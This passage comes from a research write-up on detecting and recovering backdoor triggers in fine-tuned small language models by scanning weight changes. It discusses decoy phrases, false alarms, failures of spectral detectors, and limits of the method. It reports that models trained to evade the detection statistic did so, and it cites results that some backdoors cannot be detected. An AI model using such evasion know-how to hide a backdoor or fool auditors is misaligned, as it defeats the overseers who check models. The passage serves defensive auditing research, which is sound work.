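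Dividing by a very small standard deviation can give a token a misleadingly high score. A token with clean scores of 0.99, 1.00 and 1.01 and a suspect score of only 1.12 would outrank "ledger". Khilar therefore raises the smallest standard deviations to the 20th percentile over all tokens. If that percentile were 0.1, the token's standardised score would fall from 12 to 1.2. The estimates are still rough, because the ten pairs come from only five training runs, each of which appears in four pairs.

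The calculation covers the attention and MLP matrices in layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, which gives ten sites. Each token's final score is its highest standardised score across these sites. The output is the highest-scoring token that contains only letters and has at least three characters.

### Recovery with and without standardisation

Khilar tested the method with and without standardisation on three trigger phrases. It recovered a trigger token for all three with standardisation and for none without it. Khilar concludes that the method recovers nothing without this step, but the results are more mixed in an appendix that uses an earlier version of the score. The table shows the results for the MLP matrices.

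| Base model | Raw score | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 11 of 12 | 6 of 6, on other phrases |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The outcome depended on standardisation for GPT-2 and Pythia but not for Qwen. The raw score also did well on most SmolLM2 phrases, though it failed on all three phrases in the other test of that model. The evidence supports standardisation as the safer choice across base models, although raw scores sometimes work.

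Removing the leading singular components to discard what all fine-tunes share is no substitute for comparison with clean models. Khilar tried this on three models with the trigger "Zenith protocol:", using raw scores against the base model. Removing the top five components dropped "protocol" from 1st, 3rd and 5th to about 34,000th, 3,400th and 22nd. It raised "ith", a fragment of "Zenith", from 5th, 13th and 19th to 2nd, 8th and 2nd. The leading components evidently contained the evidence for "protocol" and hid the evidence for "ith".

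### Phrases chosen after the rule was fixed

After developing the method on 23 trigger designs, Khilar wrote down a fixed procedure and applied it to new phrases. The procedure returned a trigger token for all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M (four phrases, two seeds each) and six in GPT-2-medium (two phrases, three seeds each). It also succeeded on six Qwen models, which the total excludes because Qwen's clean fine-tunes answered only 57% of the questions correctly.

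The 14 models have only six phrases among them, so they are not 14 independent tests of whether the method works on a new phrase. Earlier experiments that influenced which layers to scan also used the two GPT-2 phrases. Only the eight SmolLM2 models are new in every respect.

Each training set also contained five decoys, phrases that share part of the trigger's wording but are paired with honest answers. For "Quartz ledger:", the decoys were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". A method that only detected that some prefix was special could return "tally" or "Basalt", which would count as a failure.

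The decoys match the trigger's frequency as phrases but not as words. "Quartz" and "ledger" each occur in three of the six prefixes, while "tally" and "Basalt" each occur in one. In the development designs, every prefix appeared on 12.5% of the training prompts. At that rate, "ledger" would appear on 37.5% of the prompts and "Basalt" on 12.5%. A method that found the most common prefix words would therefore also have a perfect record.

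A comparison from the development phase suggests that exposure to the words explains much of the effect, though not all of it. In raw scores against the base model, "protocol" ranked 18,686th in an unrelated clean fine-tune, 107th in a matched control that had evidently seen the same prefixes with honest answers throughout, and between 1st and 5th in the three backdoored models. There was only one matched control, and the gap between 107th and 5th is small in a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

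Another test, on six trigger phrases, supports the same conclusion. The method recovered all six when the clean models had never seen the prefixes. When the reference model evidently had seen them, the method recovered four and returned decoy words for the other two. A test with decoys whose words repeat as often as the trigger's would show how much of the success depends on word frequency.

### False alarms from a different training recipe

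The same scores can indicate whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar compares the suspect model's highest standardised score with the highest score from clean models not used in the calibration. When all the models had the same training recipe, every backdoored model in the main experiments exceeded this threshold and no clean model did. But two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold.

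It may seem odd that gentler training makes a clean model look more suspicious. The reason probably lies in the subtraction of a clean fine-tune. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the output for some token by $c + e$, where $c$ is common to all fine-tunes and $e$ is specific to one. Subtracting one clean fine-tune from another cancels $c$. If the suspect's change is $a$ times the usual size, the difference is

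$$a(c+e) - (c+e') = (a-1)\,c + a\,e - e',$$

and part of the common change remains. The table shows the length of this difference if $c$ has length 4, $e$ and $e'$ have length 1, and all three are perpendicular.

| Suspect's learning rate | $a$ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 1 | 1.41 |
| A quarter | 0.25 | 3.17 |
| Double | 2 | 4.58 |

Either departure from the usual rate more than doubles the score, although the suspect learned nothing unusual.

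Khilar corrected this by rescaling each model's weight change to the median norm of the clean models at each site before subtracting. In the example, that sets $a$ back to 1. In the experiment, the method went from flagging two of six clean models to flagging none, and it still detected every backdoored model in that run. One model trained at twice the learning rate fell from 23 to 11 times the threshold.

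Six clean models are too few to establish a low false alarm rate. Rescaling corrects for the size of the weight change, but not for its directions or spectral shape, which can also differ between fine-tuning recipes.

A spectral detector can fail badly on adapters made with a fine-tuning method that was missing from its training data. In *Z-PEFT*, Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on features of each attention head's weight difference, including stable rank and effective rank. Its AUC was 0.999 on new adapters of the kinds in its training data. When they held out one fine-tuning method at a time, the AUC stayed above 0.99 for ordinary LoRA and three close variants but fell to 0.26 for AdaLoRA, which adjusts the rank of each matrix during training. The classifier tended to rate clean AdaLoRA adapters as more suspicious than backdoored ones.

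When the training data did include AdaLoRA adapters, the classifier separated the backdoored ones from the clean ones perfectly, relying particularly on stable rank. Whether a high or a low stable rank is suspicious may therefore depend on the fine-tuning method. An auditor who learned the rule from LoRA adapters could flag clean AdaLoRA adapters and pass backdoored ones.

Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, found a similar reversal without backdoors. A classifier separated healthy adapters from ones trained on reversed preferences, which favour harmful or unhelpful answers, with an AUC of 1.00. But the healthy adapters came from supervised fine-tuning and the others from direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The classifier may therefore have learned to detect the training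 method. It also rated every adapter built from activation differences, without gradient training, as healthier than every adapter trained on reversed preferences, even though the constructed adapters couldn't write coherent text.

### Dividing by each site's clean maximum

Some sites produce much higher scores than others even in clean models, and standardising tokens does not remove this variation. Across the sites Khilar examined, the highest standardised score from a clean model ranged from 0.9 to 14.7. The highest-scoring token overall can therefore be an irrelevant one from a noisy site. In one model whose backdoor lay deeper in the network, scanning layers 14, 16 and 18 found the trigger, but scanning every layer from 0 to 20 did not.

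Khilar divided every score by the highest clean score at its site, which improved recovery for none of nine kinds of backdoored model and worsened it for six. For ordinary backdoors in SmolLM2, recovery fell from eight of eight to three of eight.

The sites with the highest clean scores were also those with the strongest evidence of the trigger. In the MLP matrices, the clean maximum averaged 9.3 over layers 0 to 8 and 3.3 over layers 10 to 20. Both the noise and the signal at a site grow with the amount that fine-tuning changes it, so the division penalises the most informative sites. An invented example shows the effect:

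| | Early site | Late site |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score in a clean model | 10 | 3 |
| Trigger token, before division | 25 | 2 |
| Irrelevant token, before division | 4 | 9 |
| Trigger token, after division | 2.5 | 0.7 |
| Irrelevant token, after division | 0.4 | 3 |

Before division, the trigger token wins with 25 against 9. Afterwards the irrelevant token wins with 3 against 2.5.

The clean maximum is also hard to estimate. When Khilar compared two clean models site by site, the larger maximum was 2.3 to 3 times the smaller, for much the same reason that other spectral measures vary between seeds. More clean models would improve the estimate, but dividing by it would still penalise the sites where the trigger is easiest to find.

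### Signature and mechanism

A high score means that fine-tuning changed how the scanned matrices respond to a token, but not necessarily that this change produces the backdoor. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base-model value, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

That result leaves open whether the scanned weights take part in the backdoor. They might contribute even if other weights can produce the behaviour without them. Further resets support this kind of redundancy. No block of four layers was necessary for the behaviour, and removing it from three models took cumulative resets of 7, 9 and 15 layers.

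The signature can also remain after the backdoor is gone. In one Qwen model, retraining the early layers on clean data completely removed the backdoor, yet the trigger still ranked first. An auditor relying on the score alone would have flagged a model that no longer misbehaved, because the score is better evidence of what a model was trained on than of how it behaves now.

A benign fine-tune on prompts that all open with the same heading could leave a signature similar to a backdoor's. The auditor may be able to find a candidate trigger without running the suspect model, but still has to run the model with and without the trigger to confirm it.

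An auditor who has the right token can use it without understanding the mechanism. When Khilar deleted the recovered token from the prompts of six backdoored models, average attack success fell from 100% to 5%, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts. Editing the early layers so that they no longer responded to the token's direction reduced attack success to 10%. Neither result shows that the backdoor is in the scanned weights, because a model that can't detect part of its trigger will usually fail to act on it, wherever the backdoor is.

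### Limits of the experiments

All the successful tests used models with at most half a billion parameters. At 1.5 billion, Khilar tried only the raw score against the base model, not the standardised one. The raw score ranked "protocol" between 370th and 666th. Scale is a serious concern because Lelle's norm-based detector lost most of its accuracy between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

The main experiments also use a narrow task, with 171 questions about capital cities and a single hidden behaviour. The trigger appears in an eighth of the training examples, far more than an attacker might need, and most results come from two or three seeds. The search could never return a trigger made of digits or punctuation, and a topic such as classical music has no single token to find.

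Khilar also froze the token embeddings during fine-tuning. This makes the test harder in one way, because methods that look for altered embeddings won't find any. But it also confines any learned response to the trigger to the layers above, including those the method scans. If the embeddings were trainable, part of the evidence might be there instead.

In Khilar's own tests, models trained to evade the statistic did so with no measured loss of attack success or ordinary accuracy. There is also a more general theoretical limit on detection. As Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) recount in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, some backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable from honest ones, so no efficient examination of their parameters can find the backdoor.

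That limit may not apply to backdoors that an attacker installs only through the labels of poisoned data. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a defender can reconstruct the rule that recognises such a trigger, given as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used. An auditor still searching for the trigger has no such examples, and the proof doesn't cover detecting that a backdoor exists, which Kaneko treats as a separate problem.
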